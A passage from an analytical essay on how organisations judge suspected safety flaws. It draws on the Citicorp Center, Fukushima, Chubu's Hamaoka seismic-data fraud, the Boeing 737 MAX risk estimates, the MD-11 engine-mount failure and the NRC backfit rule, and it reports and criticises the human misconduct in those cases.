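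In 2020, after obtaining data from the original wind-tunnel tests, Duthinh proposed an explanation for the 1978 result. LeMessurier appears to have split a diagonal wind into loads on two adjacent faces and added them as if both were steady and peaked together, which real gust loads don't do. The tests had recorded how the loads varied over time, but the computers of the day could not calculate the force in every brace for all those readings. Engineers instead had to choose a rule for combining averages and typical fluctuations.

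An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose each face produces an average load of 40 units in a brace, with a typical fluctuation (root mean square) of 20. The 1970s method calculated the peak as the average plus 3.5 times the fluctuation, so the peak is 110 for one face, and two such peaks add up to 220. If the fluctuations are independent, their combined size is the square root of 20² + 20², or about 28.3, and the peak for both faces is 80 + 3.5 × 28.3, or about 179. Adding the two peaks would then overstate the load by more than a fifth.

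Duthinh adds that under a current American standard, engineers apply only 75 per cent of each load when winds act on both axes at once. This supports the case against LeMessurier less than it seems to, because a brace that takes the full effect of both loads would still carry 150 per cent of the load from one face. The rule reduces his doubling but does not remove it. The calculation of the forces from instant to instant is better evidence against him.

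Park and colleagues acknowledge a gap in that calculation. The Tokyo model represented the tower alone in open country, while the real tower has tall neighbours that disturb the wind, and they could not tell how this would change the result. Duthinh later found part of the answer in a lecture that LeMessurier gave in 1995. The 1970s model had included the buildings within 2,000 feet, and those tests had also shown higher overturning moments from winds square to a face. This is reassuring about the tower as a whole but less so about individual braces, because the old tests measured only the total effect at the base, not how the load was distributed over the building's height.

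The bolts are a more serious difficulty. Park and colleagues lacked a complete set of structural drawings, so they chose steel sizes for their model, adjusted them until the model was strong enough, and then compared the two wind directions. Their result means that a tower properly designed for winds square to its faces would also be safe in diagonal ones, but it doesn't establish that the Citicorp Center was designed that way. If Vardaro's account of the joints is correct, subtracting the building's full weight had left them with half the bolts they needed, whatever the wind direction. Some strengthening could then have been necessary even though LeMessurier was wrong about the diagonal wind. Duthinh himself calls the doubled stresses the major reason for the repair but not the only one.

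Other parts of the story are also inconsistent. Duthinh finds it surprising that Davenport endorsed the alarm, since Davenport had developed methods for handling random gusts. LeMessurier said he had not considered diagonal winds during the design, while his partner at the time, Robert McNamara, said he had, and had judged them less severe. The student's identity is uncertain too. Most accounts name Diane Hartley, whose Princeton thesis included calculations showing higher stresses in diagonal winds. DeCarolis, in *Citicorp Building*, believes he was the caller and says he was a first-year architecture student who knew nothing about diagonal winds.

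Repairing the tower was a good decision even if the alarm was false. If LeMessurier had given himself only one chance in ten of being right, the risk of collapse would still have been between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 160 each year, in an occupied skyscraper in the middle of Manhattan. The contractor put the cost of the construction work at $8 million, and the repair did no recorded harm to anyone.

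Secrecy is harder to defend because, although it may have prevented a panic, it also kept the calculation from other engineers who might have found a mistake in it. For more than two decades after 1995, engineering ethics teachers presented the danger as fact. Park and colleagues wrote that LeMessurier's 30-page study of the episode had apparently still not been made public.

### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

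At Fukushima Daiichi the people responsible made the opposite error. By the usual account, the plant's designers in the 1960s provided for a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on the highest wave recorded nearby. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised the figure to a little under 6 metres. Government seismologists had meanwhile warned that a great tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none was on record. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied this warning to the plant by moving the source of a great nineteenth-century tsunami from further north to the stretch off Fukushima, and calculated a wave of about 15.7 metres.

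TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption and referred the question to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for further study. The plant kept running with its existing defences. On 11 March 2011, before TEPCO had acted on the estimate, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent waves up to 15 metres high towards the coast (The Independent, *Japan's 'most dangerous' nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data*). The water knocked out the emergency power supplies that the cooling systems needed, and three reactors melted down.

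The referral was understandable, because the estimate assumed that an earthquake recorded elsewhere could happen in a place where nobody had recorded one, and specialists disagreed about whether that was reasonable. The 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one TEPCO's engineers had modelled, so the close match between the estimated 15.7 metres and the real wave was partly luck.

How the study was conducted is easier to criticise. It had no deadline for TEPCO to either refute the estimate or build defences to match it, and the company took no adequate interim measures. A higher sea wall would have taken years and a lot of money. Watertight doors, or a spare generator and batteries on higher ground, would have cost far less and would have helped in floods of many sizes. After the accident, regulators in several countries ordered broadly similar retrofits.

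### Choosing the evidence at Hamaoka

A study can also fail because someone has rigged its result. After Fukushima, Japanese operators had to show that their reactors met stricter rules before restarting them. Chubu Electric Power applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, in an area where seismologists expect a great earthquake from the Nankai Trough. The company had to establish the plant's design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must be able to withstand. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) broadly approved the company's figure in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026).

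Part of the figure came from computer simulations of a fault breaking. The details of the break vary at random, so each run produces a different seismic wave. Chubu told the regulator that it had generated 20 waves for each case and used the one closest to their average. According to Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, the company later admitted that from about 2012 its staff had produced set after set of 20 until the "representative" wave was close to the one they wanted. It admitted that after 2018 they had also chosen the wave first and then assembled 19 others so that it would be closest to the average.

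The later method came after the NRA asked Chubu in May 2018 to treat a fault just west of the plant as active, and to make the harsher assumption that its earthquakes could start 5 kilometres down instead of 8. Kamisawa suspects that staff were trying to keep the results close to the level of shaking they had already proposed, but he says this is a guess.

Drawing samples repeatedly makes it much easier to get a chosen answer. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a contractor had selected favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. If each data point was one wave, 1,000 would make 50 sets of 20. Suppose only one set in 20 gives a representative wave as mild as the company would like. An analyst who draws a single set has a 5 per cent chance of getting such a wave. An analyst who draws 50 sets and keeps the mildest has a chance of 1 −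 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. In both cases the regulator sees 20 waves and an average, and all the numbers may be calculated correctly.

The NRA learned of this from an outsider through a whistleblower scheme in February 2025, not from its own review, according to The Japan News' *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026). The regulator's staff began questioning Chubu that May. Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that the manipulation continued even then, affecting 69 of the 225 data sets under investigation. Chubu made the matter public in January 2026.

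A committee of outside lawyers reported in September that it had found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, as described in Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Staff had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Senior managers had also dismissed concerns that employees or others raised in 2019 and again in 2021.

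Chubu withdrew both applications, and its president and chairman resigned. The industry ministry ordered the company to reform itself on 6 November, and later that month Chubu penalised 13 people, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. On 1 December, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为"最严重"级别* (Zhang, 2026) relayed Japanese media reports based on unnamed sources. According to those reports, the regulator's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories, and a penalty was expected before the end of the year.

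Chubu seems to have believed that the regulator was raising a false alarm. According to Ishii's *原発規制報道 国民の経済的負担からの検証も必要*, a newspaper column critical of the regulator, the lawyers' report recorded that the company considered the very large and unlikely ground motions it had to prepare for "unrealistic". The same report acknowledged that someone could reasonably argue for balancing such demands against the social need for the plant. Chubu could have made that argument openly and let the NRA reject it, but it fabricated evidence that the danger was smaller instead.

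Because of the fraud, nobody can rely on the evidence that Hamaoka is strong enough for the earthquakes it may face, but this doesn't prove that the plant is too weak. The reactors have been idle since 2011, so the company was not relying on the false figures to run them.

### Checking a suspicion

These cases suggest that an organisation deciding whether a flaw is real needs several things, most obviously a second calculation by somebody independent. The assumptions behind that calculation have to be independent too. Hartley's calculations agreed with LeMessurier's that diagonal winds were worse, and Davenport agreed too. If all of them combined the loads on two faces in the same way, their agreement added little evidence. A useful reviewer starts from the measurements and chooses her own method of combining them. The two sides then look for the assumption that explains any difference in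 their results.

When the original calculation involves a random draw, the reviewer also needs to control that draw. Kamisawa criticises the NRA for failing to check the data behind Chubu's waves. The NRA could have run the simulation itself. It could also have required Chubu to register its method and random starting numbers before producing any waves. That would have fixed the 20 waves in advance and made further attempts easy to detect.

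A physical test can settle a disagreement that calculations cannot, and it doesn't always have to reproduce the disaster. The strain gauges on the Citicorp braces were there to warn of danger, but readings from ordinary windy days could also have shown whether diagonal winds stressed the braces more. Engineers can't create a tsunami for a test, but geologists can look inland for sand left by earlier waves, which gives evidence from long before written records.

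The study needs a deadline, and the organisation should decide at the start what happens if it passes without an answer. For a severe hazard, the safer rule is to treat the flaw as real from that date. Without such a rule, the people who would have to pay for a correction benefit from every extension. Jiji Press' *中部電、勝野氏ら元役員７人処分＝外部監視強化、「解体的再構築」へ* describes an improvement plan in which Chubu drew a similar lesson from its own scandals, concluding that when errors came to light it had put consistency with existing plans ahead of correcting them.

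Interim measures should be proportionate to the harm the suspected flaw would cause if it were real. A measure that is cheap and easy to reverse needs very little evidence. At the Citicorp Center, the generators and weather forecasts were cheap, and the team could have ended both within a day if Davenport had found a mistake. Expensive or permanent measures need more evidence, and so does shutting a system down. Aviation regulators use formal risk estimates when deciding on a shutdown.

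Somebody also has to be able to make the decision without being punished for the delay it causes. LeMessurier reported his own firm's error, and the bank and the city helped him. At Hamaoka, the people who raised concerns faced managers who wanted to keep the restart schedule.

### The objection from hindsight

All this is easy to demand after an accident. Engineers in large organisations produce many alarming estimates, and most come to nothing. Investigators pick out the one that a disaster later confirmed, and TEPCO's managers then look reckless for doubting a figure that any of their critics might have doubted in 2008. Perrow's complaint about studies of disasters applies here too, because nobody has counted the alarming estimates that other companies sent for further study without harm.

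The objection is right about the wave itself. Suppose a careful manager in 2008 had given the new estimate one chance in ten of being right and, if it was right, had expected such a wave once in 500 years. He would have put the chance of that flood at 1 in 5,000 each year, or about 1 in 1,700 over a three-year study, and could reasonably have expected no flood before the study ended. On those invented but cautious figures, the wave's arrival within three years was very bad luck, and it doesn't prove that TEPCO should have closed the plant in 2008.

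The same figures still justified buying watertight doors and putting a generator on a hill, because a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year is high for an accident that could force tens of thousands of people from their homes. The manager could have approved these measures without knowing whether the estimate was correct, since he could not rule it out and the protection would cost little compared with the harm. He could have reasoned this way in 2008, and the reasoning would have been sound even if no wave had ever come.

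Hindsight distorts the Citicorp case in the opposite direction, because the reassessment can make the repair look like a blunder. LeMessurier had to decide in a few days, during hurricane season and with the computers of 1978. If TEPCO's managers should be judged on what they knew at the time, so should he. To make this possible, the people in charge can write down, before a study starts, how likely they think the flaw is, how much harm it could do, and why they have chosen to act or wait. A reviewer can then judge the decision by that record, whether or not an accident follows.

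## Deciding whether to keep operating until the fix is ready

A permanent fix can take months or years to design, test and install, and somebody has to decide what to do with the flawed systems in the meantime. One option is to stop them all, as Sweden did with several reactors after the clogging at Barsebäck. Another is to restrict their use, for example by closing a bridge to heavy lorries. The operator can also keep using them with an extra procedure or inspection, or without any change.

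The expected number of accidents before the fix is *a* × *N* × *T* × (1 − *f*), where *a* is the number of accidents the flaw would cause per unit per year if nothing were done, *N* is the number of units in service, *T* is the number of years until the fix, and *f* is the fraction of the risk that the interim measure removes.

Suppose a flaw would cause one accident per 1,000 unit-years, 500 units are in service and the fix is two years away. With no interim measure, the expected number of accidents is 1, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. A procedure that removes 90 per cent of the risk cuts the expected number to 0.1 and the chance to about 10 per cent. Stopping every unit removes this risk but costs money and can create others, for instance if travellers drive instead of flying.

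The decision is easy when the fix is quick, because a short stoppage causes little disruption. Most of the Airbus A320s recalled in November 2025 needed only a few hours of work. The FAA faced a harder decision with the Boeing 737 MAX in late 2018, because the fix would take months, the fleet was large and *f* was a guess.

### How the MAX's software could push the nose down

The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit higher and further forward. In its return-to-service summary, the FAA (2020) explains that in a few unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wing meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle (a high angle of attack), MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser at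 the tail to push the nose down.

The MAX has two sensors that measure this angle, but the original MCAS acted on only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with electric switches on the control wheel, but five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS would issue another command, and this would repeat for as long as the sensor was wrong. Several commands could leave the stabiliser so far out of position that the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column alone. They could stop the sequence with two cut-out switches, but first they had to recognise the problem while the same bad sensor was setting off other warnings.

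Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A repairer had miscalibrated its replacement angle-of-attack sensor. The FAA received data from the flight recorder on 4 November, made a first risk assessment the next day and issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November. The directive required crews to follow a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves without their command. According to FlightGlobal, it told pilots how to recover but did not mention MCAS. The FAA treated the directive as an interim measure and instructed Boeing to change the software.

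The recorder also showed that the same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew had used the cut-out switches and landed safely at their destination. The FAA concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness" could work out what was wrong and correct it with existing procedures. This was a lot to infer from one flight, since the data covered two crews who had faced the fault and the other crew had crashed.

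### The estimate of 15 crashes

On 3 December 2018, FAA engineers completed a fuller estimate using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly and that Boeing would leave the software as it was. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the result was more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, even with the directive in force. The Columbian gives the exact figures as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths. It reports that FAA policy requires at least an airworthiness directive when the predicted number of crashes exceeds 0.02, and that the figure for the MAX was 770 times that threshold.

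An FAA review board in Seattle considered the analysis on 11 December. The agency expected new software by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying in the meantime.

The figure of 15 crashes became notorious when the committee published it a year later. Most of those crashes would have happened in later decades, with thousands of aircraft flying and the flaw still uncorrected, so the figure does not by itself show that the FAA should have grounded the MAX. That decision depends on the much smaller number of crashes to expect before July 2019.

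### How much depended on the crews

The published figures allow a rough estimate of that number. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes is about 1.07 per 10,000 aircraft-years. The fleet numbered about 240 at the time of the Lion Air crash, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft over the next five months, or about 30 a month. At that pace the fleet would have reached 480 by early July. An average of 360 aircraft over those eight months gives 240 aircraft-years and about 0.026 expected crashes.

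If only 1 crew in 100 fails to cope, there are about 100 faults for every crash. The FAA's figures therefore imply that two or three crews would face a false MCAS activation before the new software arrived. The table shows how the risk changes if crews cope less well than the FAA assumed.

| Share of crews who fail to cope | Expected crashes before July 2019 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
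| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.026 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 1 in 4 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.3 | 72% |

These numbers are approximate. If the aircraft would average only 15 years of flying within the period the FAA had in mind, the FAA's estimate of 15.4 crashes would cover half as many aircraft-years, and every expected number in the table would double. The ratios between the rows would stay the same, and they show that the decision depended largely on one input. There was a reasonable case for continuing to fly if that input was 1 in 100, but at 1 in 2 another crash was more likely than not.

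By December 2018 there was reason to doubt the FAA's assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to cope. The MAX was certified in March 2017, and by the time of the Lion Air crash the fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft and accumulated perhaps 190 aircraft-years. At the FAA's rate, the chance of an MCAS crash in that time was about 2 per cent. Either Lion Air had been very unlucky or its crews had been less likely to cope than the FAA now assumed. The FAA could reply that pilots would do better after reading its directive. But then the 1 in 100 was mostly a guess about how much the directive would help, and the directive did not mention MCAS.

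Under FAA guidance, pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), Peter DeFazio, the chairman of the House Transportation Committee, said the FAA had concluded that 99 crews in 100 would comply with the directive and react within 10 seconds. Boeing had better evidence from a simulator test in 2012, in which the committee found that one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and had called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it had told the FAA or the airlines.

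The FAA could have tested its assumption fairly quickly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 crews would fail, about 300 crews in a row would have to cope. A much smaller test could have ruled out the highest failure rates, since 5 successes in a row are enough to reject a rate of 1 in 2, and 29 are enough to reject 1 in 10. The crews would have to be ordinary airline pilots who had read the directive and did not know which fault was coming. The FAA did schedule simulator tests in Miami for 13 March 2019, to help decide what training pilots would need for the new software.

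Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March, killing all 157 people on board. Under the FAA's assumption about crews, the chance of another MCAS crash by that date had been about 1 in 90.

By then the MAX had suffered roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights, according to industry estimates, based on unofficial data, quoted in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. If each aircraft makes five flights a day, the FAA's figure of 15.4 crashes corresponds to about 0.06 per million flights, less than a thirtieth of that rate. Two crashes are too few to measure a rate well, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

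### The FAA's and Boeing's defence

The day after the second crash, the FAA told other countries that it had no data to act on. China, Britain and the rest of Europe were among those that stopped MAX flights before the United States, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite tracking data and wreckage pointed to a link with the Lion Air crash. The fleet had by then reached 387 aircraft.

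An FAA spokesman later said it had been clear from the start that the aircraft was unsafe, and that the December analysis had helped the agency choose what to do about it. He added that such analyses often overstate risk out of caution. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, defended his predecessors at a congressional hearing in December 2019. "Immediate aggressive action was being taken," he said, according to Aerospace America. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own TARAM analysis had been consistent with the FAA's, and that the directive and the software timetable had followed the established process.

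Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, made the more general argument to the House Transportation Committee's staff that pilots are part of the system and the FAA relies on them to do certain things. No airliner could fly without this reliance, but a regulator that relies on pilots to counter a particular fault needs to know how often they will succeed, and the FAA had not measured that.

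The most important input to the MAX analysis was optimistic, so the claim that these analyses overstate risk does not fit that case. Boeing's agreement would add little support if its engineers had used the same figure for crews. Dickson also told the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. He later wrote to the committee that the agency had known a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down, and that it had decided on a design change by the time it issued the directive. Yet in a February 2019 briefing, Bahrami and his colleagues had told two members of Congress that the crash was a "one-off".

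The FAA also had options short of grounding. Halting deliveries at 240 aircraft would have reduced the flying done by July from 240 to 160 aircraft-years, cutting the risk by a third without taking any aircraft away from an airline. The FAA could have required every crew to practise the fault in a simulator, and could have explained MCAS to them. In January 2019, however, Boeing proposed written training only, arguing that the difference MCAS made did "not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". The FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned Boeing that it was proceeding at its own risk.

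### The review of the method

Congress ordered an independent review of TARAM, which the National Academies published as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). FAA managers declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the reviewers, who therefore had to work without the most relevant example.

Their main criticism of how the FAA uses the results is that it compares a single best estimate of the risk with its guideline. Its engineers sometimes check what happens if one input takes an extreme value, but they do not combine the uncertainties in all the inputs into a range. The decision is clear if the whole range lies on one side of the guideline, but if the guideline falls inside the range, the reviewers advise the FAA to collect more data or to give more weight to other considerations, such as whether the system has a backup. The range for the MAX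 would probably have included the guideline, because in December 2018 nobody could rule out any row of the table above, and the chance of a crash before the fix ranged from 2.5 to 72 per cent.

The reviewers also found a gap in the rules of the FAA's Seattle office, which oversees the Boeing airliners in production. When the office's board decides whether a condition is unsafe, it considers the calculated risk and other factors, including whether a single failure could be catastrophic. If it finds the condition unsafe, it sets the urgency of the correction using only the calculated risk to the fleet over the next 90 days and the calculated time until the accumulated risk reaches a limit. MCAS's dependence on one sensor could therefore count as a reason to require a fix but had no documented role in deciding how soon. On the rough figures above, the 90-day risk was under 1 per cent, assuming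 1 crew in 100 failed.

Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he had estimated the chance of crew error in a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to mishandle a certain failure. Their estimates varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100 as reasonable. The method, he said, "takes something that’s really qualitative and makes it look quantitative."

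The National Academies found no documented process for independent experts to check the FAA's risk estimates or the decisions based on them, and recommended that the agency study how to set one up for significant problems. Such checks would have been difficult at the time because the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. The Academies also asked the FAA to start measuring how crews perform in a wide range of situations, so that data would replace guesses like Jones's. The FAA said it was reviewing the report carefully, and Jones had heard from former colleagues that it was already setting up a group to improve the analyses.

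### Smoke from a safety device

The FAA's staff disagreed openly over a later problem with the same aircraft. The MAX's engines contain a load reduction device, which lets certain bolts separate when fan damage throws the engine out of balance. This reduces vibration and protects the engine, the wing and nearby structure. It can also release oil into the engine's airflow, and some of that air supplies the cabin and cockpit.

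Birds set off the device on two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023. The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue* reports that smoke filled the cabin on a flight from Havana in March and the cockpit on a flight from New Orleans in December. The captain of the second flight had trouble seeing past the first officer, a few feet away. Both aircraft landed safely. An October 2024 FAA report, quoted by FlightGlobal, estimated that smoke from the left engine could cut cockpit visibility to five inches within 30 seconds.

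Boeing told the FAA in January 2024 that the December event did not meet its criteria for a safety issue, but changed its mind three days later. It sent pilots a bulletin in February. In July it agreed with the FAA on a permanent fix, software that detects when the device has operated and closes a valve to limit the flow of contaminated air. The fix would take more than three years.

The FAA's accident investigators wanted all MAX operators to change their takeoff procedure until the fix was ready. The engineers in its Aircraft Certification Service, which had the final say, disagreed. They argued that a new procedure could add to the pilots' workload and create new hazards, and they ordered only the permanent fix. Two large pilots' unions also took opposite sides.

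The engineers' objection is serious, because a changed takeoff procedure affects every takeoff and smoke is very rare. By the end of 2023, the MAX had been in airline service for about five years, not counting the grounding, and two smoke events had occurred. At that rate, about 1.8 more would occur in the four and a half years to mid-2028. If 1 in 100 of them would otherwise end in a crash and the new procedure prevented all of those crashes, it would prevent an expected 0.018 crashes. US airlines fly about 600 affected MAXs, which would make nearly 5 million takeoffs over the period at five flights a day each. The procedure would therefore do more harm than good if it caused more than about one crash per 270 million takeoffs.

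If 1 smoke event in 10 would end in a crash, the break-even point is once in 27 million takeoffs, and the case for the procedure is much stronger. As with MCAS, the answer depends on how well a surprised crew copes. A simulator could help settle it, but airlines' simulators did not properly reproduce the device or the smoke.

In April 2026, the US Transportation Department's inspector general published *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events*, whose full title adds that "Further Assessment Is Warranted". The report found that the FAA's review board had not addressed all of the investigators' safety concerns. The investigators had complained that the risk assessment "relied too heavily on human judgement" and might not be conservative enough. The National Academies had written something similar four years earlier. The inspector general did not find that the board had made the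 wrong choice, but asked the FAA to inform pilots of the risk, make sure airlines train them for smoke in the cockpit, and monitor the timetable for the fix. The FAA agreed to all three requests.

### The MD-11's engine mount

A manufacturer can also skip this calculation by deciding that a fault is harmless. On 4 November 2025, UPS flight 2976, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11 freighter, crashed just after takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. Its left engine had separated from the wing, along with the pylon that attached it. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* listed 14 deaths, 11 of them on the ground, and Aviation Week later reported 15. The FAA grounded the MD-11 after the crash.

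The back of the pylon hangs from the wing by a joint with a spherical bearing, a metal ball that can swivel inside a ring called the race. Two lugs hold the bearing in place. On the accident aircraft, both lugs had broken and the race had split in two around its circumference. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues Update on UPS MD-11 Investigation*, investigators found that fatigue cracks had started at a groove designed into the race and had spread across about 75 per cent of the broken surface before the rest gave way. These findings were preliminary, and the investigators had not yet ruled on the cause.

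Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, knew that these races could break. According to the NTSB, Boeing sent operators a service letter on 7 February 2011 about four earlier failures on three aircraft. The letter recommended inspecting the bearings but did not require operators to replace them. Boeing's reasoning was that a failed bearing "would not result in a safety of flight condition", according to the NTSB's summary, quoted by FlightGlobal.

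In the formula above, Boeing had set *a* at or near zero. If a broken race cannot cause an accident, the number of aircraft and the years they fly do not affect the risk, and there is no reason to hurry. Boeing's judgement was wrong if the NTSB's account of the sequence is correct. Aviation Week reports that the broken lugs were evidence against Boeing's analysis, and that a failed bearing had started the chain of events that led to the aircraft losing its engine.

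There had been signs that the analysis was wrong. Boeing received its first report of a broken race 23 years before the crash, and one of the lugs on that aircraft was bent. This suggests that a broken race could put loads on the lugs that they were not meant to carry. The MD-11 was also developed from the DC-10, which had a similar bearing. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator for the FAA and the NTSB, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had called failures of the race a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin. He was surprised that Boeing did not do the same in 2011. He also questioned how UPS had acted on the letter.

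The DC-10's history also shows that interim inspections can introduce risk. After an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine and crashed in 1979, regulators grounded 274 of the aircraft. They lifted the grounding once the NTSB had traced the crash to maintenance workers, who had damaged the engine mount by using a forklift to reattach the engine. According to Guzzetti, the airline had removed the engine to inspect the same bearing. If an inspection requires taking a critical joint apart, the decision to keep operating should account for the risk of doing so as well as the risk the inspection removes.

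### Errors that recur

Of the three mistakes that recur in these cases, the most obvious is counting on operators to catch the fault. The FAA stopped doing this when it set the conditions for the MAX's return in 2020. It required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The new software compares both sensors, allows one nose-down command per event and stops before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft with the column. An interim measure often cannot meet this standard, because a procedure may be all that is available at short notice. But the regulator can at least test how often ordinary crews succeed with the procedure, and restrict use until the results are in.

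Interim periods also tend to run longer than planned. The FAA expected the MAX's new software by July 2019 but didn't approve it until November 2020. Much of the delay came from a more thorough review. The engineers first changed when MCAS would activate and reset, then widened the work to the whole system and found another very unlikely failure that needed a quick response from the crew. If the MAX had kept flying throughout the two-year wait, with Boeing still delivering 30 a month, the fleet would have grown from 240 to 960 and accumulated 1,200 aircraft-years. Exposure would have been five times as great as under the original schedule, although the wait was only three times as long.

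The inspector general gave a similar warning about the load reduction device, because Boeing keeps building aircraft that will need the retrofit. One safeguard is to set a date when permission to operate expires. The regulator then has to recalculate the risk with the current fleet and the new completion date, and either tighten the restrictions or explain why it hasn't. The inspections Boeing recommended for the MD-11 had been in place for more than 14 years when flight 2976 crashed, and no permanent fix was due to replace them.

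The third mistake is to treat a quiet period as proof that the danger was exaggerated. Nobody reported another activation of the load reduction device in the two years to January 2026. But if smoke events occur at the earlier rate of two in five years, the chance of seeing none in two years is about 45 per cent, so their absence is very little evidence either way.

The MD-11's record was even weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The aircraft had flown for decades without losing an engine in this way, but nearly all of those flights had sound bearings, so they were not evidence of what happens when one breaks. The only relevant evidence was the four known failures. Even if a broken race led to a crash half the time, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of four failures without a crash. Boeing's belief that the fault was harmless therefore rested almost entirely on its own analysis, and the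 bent lug from the first failure was a reason to redo that analysis.

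## Deciding which retrofits are worth their cost

A permanent fix can cost from a few hours of a mechanic's time to many millions of dollars per reactor. Regulators seldom argue about the price when a flaw is likely to kill people soon. Most retrofits are harder to judge, because they make an unlikely accident somewhat less likely or less harmful. The regulator then has to decide whether owners of existing systems must pay for protection that it would require in new ones. Exempting the existing systems is called grandfathering.

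### The arguments over grandfathering

A safety feature usually costs much more to add later than to include in the original design. In a nuclear plant, workers may have to cut through concrete or work in radioactive areas, and the plant earns nothing while it is shut. An old plant also has fewer years left to benefit from the feature. Suppose a feature costs $5 million in a new plant that will run for 60 years and $15 million in an old one with 20 years left. Each year of protection costs about $83,000 in the new plant and $750,000 in the old one, or nine times as much. The $15 million might buy more safety if it were spent elsewhere.

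Owners also argue from fairness. They built what the regulator approved and borrowed money based on that approval. If the regulator could change the requirements whenever its staff changed their minds, lenders would charge more to finance every future plant.

On the other side, a given flaw is as dangerous to people living near an old reactor as it would be near a new one, and they never agreed to accept more risk because the plant is old. The owner's reliance on the approval is also a weaker argument when the approval was based on a mistake. An owner who trusted a wrong flood estimate may have a grievance, but it's hard to see why the neighbours should bear the risk of the flood.

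Grandfathering can also prolong the life of the systems it exempts. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission limits for new power plants but exempted most existing ones. The economist Robert Stavins has argued that such rules give owners a reason to keep old plants running instead of replacing them. An owner who decides against a retrofit because a plant has only a few years left may therefore end up running it for much longer.

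American bridge standards required a ship-collision calculation for new bridges but only recommended it for old ones, including the Key Bridge. The calculation costs little, however old the bridge is. Expense and a short remaining life can be reasons not to rebuild an old system, but they are poor reasons not to assess it.

### The American backfit rule

American nuclear law is a compromise between these positions. Every plant must provide a minimum level of protection whatever the cost, and above that level the NRC weighs the cost of each new requirement.

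The NRC calls a new or changed requirement for an already approved plant a backfit. Its rule on the subject, 10 CFR 50.109, appears as it stood in July 2026 in eCFR's *Backfitting*, part of the US government's online code of regulations. The rule covers changes to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation. It applies to new interpretations by NRC staff as well as to new regulations, so the staff cannot avoid it by rereading an old requirement more strictly. A 2020 draft of NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* puts the questions in roughly this order:

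1. Is the proposed change a backfit, and does the rule protect the plant in question?
2. Does the change fall under one of the exceptions? If it does, the staff document their reasons and skip the remaining questions.
3. Would the change bring a substantial increase in the overall protection of public health and safety, or of national security?
4. Does that increase justify the direct and indirect costs to the plant, including the cost of shutting it down for the work?

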